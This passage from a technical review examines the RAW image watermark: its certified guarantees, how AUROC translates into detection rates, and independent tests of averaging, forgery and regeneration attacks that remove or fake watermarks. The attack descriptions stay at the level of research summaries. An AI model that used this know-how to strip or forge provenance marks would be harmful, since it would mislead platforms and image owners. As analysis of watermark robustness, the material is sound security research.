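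The theorem allows any radius γ, so Alice could choose a larger one, but this lowers the threshold. Suppose the calibration images put the threshold at a smoothed score of 2.05 before the allowance for attacks. With σ = 0.05, a radius of 0.1 lowers it to 0.05, and the detector accepts images whose average classifier output is as low as 0.52. A radius of 0.2 lowers it to −1.95, or an average output of 0.026. The limit on misses still holds, but many clean images may pass. A larger σ would reduce the loss, provided the classifier still recognised the watermark under heavier noise.

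γ also has a limit that no choice of σ can remove. At a PSNR of 29.1 dB, a watermarked image of this size is about 31 away from its clean original. If γ were 31 or more, the guarantee would cover an attack that restores the original. The detector would then have to label at least a fraction 1 − α of the clean originals as watermarked. With α at 1%, the false alarm rate on those images would be at least 99%.

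Protection against forgery tightens the limit. Suppose Alice wants the mark to survive any change smaller than one radius, and a clean original to fail detection after any change smaller than a second radius. The two radii can then add up to at most 31, the distance between the original and the marked image. A fainter mark lowers this limit. At RivaGAN's PSNR of 36.4 dB, the distance would be only about 13.

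### What else has to be true

The calibration images must not come from the training set. A classifier usually scores images it has trained on higher than new ones, so calibrating on training images would make the threshold too high, and Alice would miss more than α of her future images. Xian and colleagues use the same symbol for the watermarked training images and the calibration images, and do not say that Alice should keep them separate. Doing so is easy but requires more images.

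Future images must also come from the same distribution as the calibration images. If Alice calibrates on landscapes and then switches to line drawings, the theorem no longer applies. In the text simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, such a mismatch raised the miss rate to between 80% and 99.8%. They had calibrated a detector on unedited text with a 10% limit on misses, then replaced 15% of the words or word fragments in the test texts.

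Even when both conditions hold, the limit is an average over Alice's images, so up to a fraction α of them could have no protection. If Cathy can query the detector, she may be able to find those images and use only them.

Finally, the proof assumes that the detector averages over the noise exactly. In practice it can average only a finite number of noisy copies, and the theorem does not account for the resulting error. With the test's settings, the allowance γ/σ is 0.02. Near an average output of 0.9, that is a change of about 0.0035 in the average, so a rough estimate could easily be off by more than the allowance. Alice may need thousands of noisy copies per image, each requiring another pass through the classifier. The limit for unattacked images can still hold despite this error if she scores calibration and test images in the same way, but the protection against attacks depends on an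 accurate average.

### Other certified watermarks

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) address both removal and forgery in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*. They start from HiDDeN with a 30-bit message and call an image watermarked if at least 25 bits match. Their best method decodes many noisy copies of an image and takes the median share of matching bits. From the spread of the results, they calculate a lower and an upper limit on that share after any change smaller than a radius *R*. No such change can remove the mark from a marked image whose lower limit is above the threshold, or forge a mark on a clean image whose upper limit is below it.

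These certificates apply to individual images, whereas RAW's theorem is about the whole population of Alice's future images. Jiang and colleagues count how many of their test images they can certify, but do not turn that count into a guaranteed error rate for new images. They do account for the finite number of noisy copies, with 99.9% confidence for each image.

Allowing for sampling error limits the radius they can certify. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies give the right answer, one can conclude at this confidence only that at least 99.93% of all possible copies would. With their σ of 0.1, that caps the radius at about 0.3. Their images are 128 × 128 pixels, and if colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by one level is a distance of 0.87. So the certificates cover real edits, unlike RAW's tested guarantee, but only very small ones. Smoothing also helped against larger changes.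 Under strong JPEG compression, ordinary HiDDeN missed up to 25% of marked images, while the smoothed version missed almost none.

*Spread them Apart* (2025) proves a different kind of limit, on the largest change to any single pixel value. Its secret key selects pairs of pixels, and the protection depends on half the difference between the two values in each pair. For example, if two values differ by 0.1, an attacker has to change at least one of them by 0.05 or more to make them equal. This guarantee doesn't require noisy copies of the image.

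A guarantee can also cover some of the geometric edits that RAW's theorem leaves out. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, smooth over small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale as well as over pixel noise. For pixel noise they use σ of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 with 100,000 noisy copies, which caps the radius at about 0.4, 1.0 and 1.9. Image quality drops a lot at the larger radii. For StegaStamp on MS-COCO, PSNR fell from 30.8 dB without noise training to 27.2, 24.0 and 19.9 dB.

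Zhang and colleagues also found that training for certified robustness can make forgery easier. They estimated the watermark from a single marked image and added it to a clean one. With ordinary StegaStamp, the decoder read 68% of the owner's bits correctly from the forged image, compared with 50% for guessing. After training with the strongest noise, it read 95% correctly. Adding a penalty during training made forgery only slightly harder. At the lowest noise level, with the watermark estimated from 30 marked images, the penalty reduced the share of bits read correctly from 91% to 88%.

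## How well the watermark survives changes and attacks

The guarantee that Xian and colleagues tested covers only changes too small for an ordinary image file to record, so evidence that RAW survives larger changes has to come from experiments. Two teams have published such experiments, and their results differ even for unaltered images.

### The authors' test

Xian and colleagues tested RAW on 1,000 new images from each of their two sources and on watermarked versions of the same images. They ran the tests five times, with a new watermark each time. On unaltered images, the AUROC was 0.98 for both sources.

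They then applied six ordinary edits and three regeneration attacks. A regeneration attack re-creates an image with a generative or compression model to preserve the content while weakening the watermark. The attacker needs only the marked image and a publicly available model, with no knowledge of the watermark. The table gives the AUROC after each edit or attack.

| Change | RAW, MS-COCO | RivaGAN, MS-COCO | RAW, DiffusionDB | RivaGAN, DiffusionDB |
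|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Cropping | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Blur | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Noise | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Colour jitter (brightness) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| First compression model | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Second compression model | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
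| Diffusion model | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Reported average | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

RAW's average is about 0.1 higher than RivaGAN's, but on MS-COCO RivaGAN did better on five of the six ordinary edits. Rotation accounts for more than half of the gap. Without it, the MS-COCO averages would be 0.91 for RAW and 0.87 for RivaGAN.

A right-angle rotation is also easy to undo. RivaGAN's owner could test each image in all four orientations, though this could produce up to four times as many false alarms. Other angles are harder to handle. Abud and colleagues found that such rotations defeated many otherwise robust watermarks, and Xian and colleagues did not test them. It isn't obvious why RAW survives rotation, since the training edits that Xian and colleagues list include flips and crops but no rotations. Perhaps the classifier relies more on the pattern's texture than on its layout.

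RAW's lead on regeneration attacks is more impressive, but the comparison is uneven. RAW's mark changes the pixels much more than RivaGAN's, and a stronger mark should be harder to remove. This fits Xian and colleagues' own experiments, in which the average AUROC under the nine changes rose when they increased $c_1$ and $c_2$, the strengths of the two patterns.

StegaStamp, which also makes a strong mark, averaged 0.93 on MS-COCO and 0.92 on DiffusionDB. These averages are slightly better than RAW's, but the difference is within the variation between runs (standard deviation 0.03). Xian and colleagues object that StegaStamp lowers image quality to achieve this. Its FID is much worse than RAW's, but its PSNR is only one or two decibels lower.

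The RAW paper reports a 70% improvement in average AUROC over frequency-based methods and 13% over encoder-decoder methods. The 70% is relative to DwtDct, the weakest method in the test. Compared with DwtDctSvd, which averaged 0.75 on MS-COCO, the improvement is 23%. The 13% is relative to RivaGAN and leaves out StegaStamp.

Robustness also takes more training data than basic detection. In the fine-tuning experiment, increasing the training images from 100 to 500 left the AUROC on unaltered images at 0.99 but raised the average under the nine changes from 0.85 to 0.91 on MS-COCO and from 0.81 to 0.93 on DiffusionDB. A larger classifier also helped. The small ResNet-9 averaged 0.82 on MS-COCO and 0.80 on DiffusionDB, while ResNet-34 averaged 0.93 and 0.94.

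### From AUROC to images caught

Alice has to choose one threshold, whereas AUROC summarises all of them, so very different detectors can have the same AUROC. Suppose 10% of clean images score above every marked image, and the rest score below every marked image. The AUROC is 0.90, but a detector with a 1% false alarm rate catches no marked images. If instead 10% of marked images score below every clean image and the rest score above every clean image, the AUROC is again 0.90, but the detector can catch 90% of marked images with no false alarms.

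A standard model between these extremes assumes that both sets of scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. Let *d* be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and *f* the false alarm rate. With Φ for the standard normal cumulative distribution function,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{detection rate} = \Phi\big(d - \Phi^{-1}(1-f)\big)$$

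For an AUROC of 0.90, *d* is 1.81, meaning the average score of marked images is 1.81 standard deviations above the clean average. A false alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the clean average. The threshold is therefore 0.51 standard deviations above the marked average, and only 30% of marked images reach it.

| AUROC | Where RAW had this value | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% |
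|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Unaltered images | 72% | 43% |
| 0.92 | Average of nine changes, MS-COCO | 37% | 13% |
| 0.90 | Average of nine changes, DiffusionDB | 30% | 10% |
| 0.83 | Diffusion model, MS-COCO | 16% | 4% |

These percentages are illustrations. A neural classifier's scores often cluster near 0 and 1, so RAW's real detection rates could be much better or worse. Xian and colleagues do not report detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate, although 1,000 clean images per source would have been enough for a fair estimate at 1%.

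Other researchers now routinely report detection rates at low false alarm rates. *WAVES*, a benchmark of watermark robustness (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), measures detection at a false alarm rate of 0.1% because a high AUROC does not guarantee good detection at low false alarm rates. Abud and colleagues used 0.01%.

RAW's limit on misses might also lead to many false positives. Under the model, at an AUROC of 0.98, a threshold that misses only 1% of Alice's unaltered images would wrongly flag 28% of clean images.

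### Estimating the repeated pattern

In the nine tests above, the attacker works on one image at a time. But Cathy may have many of Alice's images, and RAW adds the same pattern to all of them. If she averages a large collection, the differing contents blur into a nearly uniform field, but the pattern stays. If she also had the matching originals, she could compare each pair, and the content would cancel out.

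*Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?*, the NeurIPS 2024 version of the steganalysis study by Yang, Ci and colleagues, tried this on twelve watermarks. The table shows results for five of them, with an attacker who has 5,000 marked images. For the last three, the score is the share of message bits that the decoder read correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Measure | Before the attack | With matching originals | Without them |
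|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Tree-Ring | AUROC | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| DwtDctSvd | Bits correct | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| RivaGAN | Bits correct | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| HiDDeN | Bits correct | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

When the attacker had the matching originals, the attack reduced RAW's detector to chance at every collection size tested, even with only five pairs. It also effectively recovered the unmarked images. The attacked images had a PSNR of 57.7 dB relative to the originals, a typical difference of a third of one brightness level.

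Alice never publishes her originals, but Bob has them because he generated them. If Bob adds the mark himself, he should not offer to mark pictures that customers upload, since every customer would then have both the original and the marked version.

When an attacker without the originals used unrelated photographs in their place, the AUROC fell to 0.57. That is hard to distinguish from guessing, because Yang and colleagues tested on only 100 images, and with so few, chance alone can move an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.04. The attacked images had a PSNR of 28.0 dB, close to the 28.8 dB of the marked images before the attack.

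Smaller collections gave even lower AUROCs, down to 0.13 with five images. Yang and colleagues describe this as more effective removal, but that is doubtful, because an AUROC of 0.13 means the detector still separates the two groups well, with the scores reversed. A pattern estimated from five images also contains a lot of content that isn't part of the watermark, and the PSNR fell to 17.9 dB.

RAW did not reach its published performance when Yang and colleagues tested it. They measured 0.71 before any attack, while Xian and colleagues report 0.98. A difference in watermark strength can't explain the gap, since the two teams measured almost the same PSNR. Yang and colleagues do not comment on the gap or describe how they trained the classifier. One possible cause is too little training data, since Xian and colleagues got 0.70 on the same source after fine-tuning on only ten images.

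A better classifier would not have stopped the attack that used matching originals, because that attack left almost nothing in the images to detect. It might have done better against the attacker without originals, whose estimate was less exact.

Xian and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They don't discuss the attack in their NeurIPS paper, although Yang and colleagues had posted their preprint in June 2024.

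### Forgery and possible defences

Someone who knows the pattern can also add it to other pictures. Yang and colleagues showed this for the Tree-Ring watermark, with an attacker who had a collection of marked images. The forgeries completely fooled a detector set to a 1% false alarm rate. When the attacker had 500 or more images, the forgeries' scores overlapped with those of genuine marked images, so no threshold could separate the two.

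They did not try to forge RAW's mark, but there is little reason to expect it to resist forgery. Because the pattern is fixed, anyone who adds an accurate copy to an image gets almost exactly what Alice's own program would have produced. Forgery would hurt Alice more than removal, which loses her one claim, because it would make every detection weaker evidence that an image is hers.

One defence is to use several patterns, so that the attacker's average mixes them. With three patterns in a collection of 5,000 images, Tree-Ring's AUROC after the attack was above 0.7, compared with less than 0.2 for a single pattern and 1.00 before the attack. For DwtDctSvd, mixing more than four watermarks backfired when the attacker had no originals, and fewer than 10% of the bits were decoded correctly. Yang and colleagues call the approach a temporary workaround. It would be especially awkward for RAW,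 which needs a separate classifier for each pattern.

Yang and colleagues instead recommend watermarks that adapt to the image, as RivaGAN's and HiDDeN's do, but these can also fail. In *ResGuard*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five encoder-decoder methods against an attacker who had one original image and its watermarked version. After the attack, the decoders read only 60% of the bits correctly on average in other images. HiDDeN fell to 52%, although it was barely affected in the earlier study. Wang and colleagues retrained the methods with noise as the only simulated edit, which may explain part of the difference, but one method trained on five kinds of edits still fell to 57%.

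They address this by training the encoder so that its changes differ from image to image, which raised the average to 99.8%. RAW could not do the same without giving up its fixed pattern, which is the main reason it is fast.

### Regeneration attacks and removal contests

The diffusion attack in RAW's test comes from *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. Their attacker has only watermarked images, does not know the watermarking method and cannot query the detector. In their experiments, regeneration removed 98% of RivaGAN's watermarks while keeping the PSNR above 30 dB.

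They also prove a limit that applies to every possible detector. The attack converts the image into another representation, adds noise with standard deviation σ and reconstructs a picture. Let Δ be the distance between the marked image and its original, and *L* the factor by which the conversion stretches or shrinks that distance. After the attack,

$$\text{detection rate} \le \Phi\!\left(\frac{L\Delta}{\sigma} - \Phi^{-1}(1-f)\right)$$

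This is the normal model from above, with *LΔ/σ* in place of *d*. If the ratio is 1, no detector can catch more than about 9% of marked images at a 1% false alarm rate. A larger Δ raises the limit, which fits the good results of RAW and StegaStamp, the two most visible marks by PSNR in Xian and colleagues' comparison. The theorem does not cover how good the picture looks after that much noise, which depends on the generative model. Generative models have improved a lot since 2024.

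Abud and colleagues found in 2026 that regeneration damaged watermarks more than any other kind of attack. The most damaging versions used FLUX, a newer image generator, or "rinsing", which regenerates an image several times. Watermarks added to finished images were damaged most. Some marks built into the generator survived much better, but Alice can't use those.

A contest at NeurIPS 2024 had similar results. Ding, An and colleagues, in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*, report that 298 teams made 2,722 submissions, and that the top five teams on average removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images while keeping image quality high. In one track the teams knew the watermarking methods, which were variants of Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, but not their settings. In the other they knew nothing about the watermark. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution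 to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, report that after their winning attacks, detectors with a 0.1% false alarm rate still recognised about 4% of the images in each track. StegaStamp had slightly outscored RAW in Xian and colleagues' test.

Later attacks are more general. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) describes a single trained remover that worked on seven families of watermarks. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that adding a second watermark suppressed the first in all eight methods tested, with much less damage to the image than diffusion attacks cause. In tests by Abud and colleagues, however, most watermarks added to finished images survived a different method's mark fairly well, but not a second mark from the same method. Methods with a secret key could survive even that if the second mark used a different key. Alice's pattern works somewhat like a key,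 so her mark might survive if Cathy added her own RAW pattern, but that is a guess.

Most of this work did not test RAW. RAW is not among the 32 watermarks that Abud and colleagues tested, the five in *ResGuard* or the known methods in the contest. The 2024 averaging study seems to be the only independent test of RAW so far.

Removing a watermark can leave detectable traces. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained a separate detector for each of six removal attacks. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, each detector identified at least 99% of the processed images. In a further check on five of the attacks, only one of 750 images lost its watermark, stayed close to the source image and went undetected by the removal detector.

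Traces of watermark removal give a platform a useful second way to find suspicious images. They help Alice less, because they show that someone processed the image but not that it was hers. The six attacks do not include averaging. With matching originals, averaging recovers almost exactly the clean image, so it probably leaves much less of a trace.
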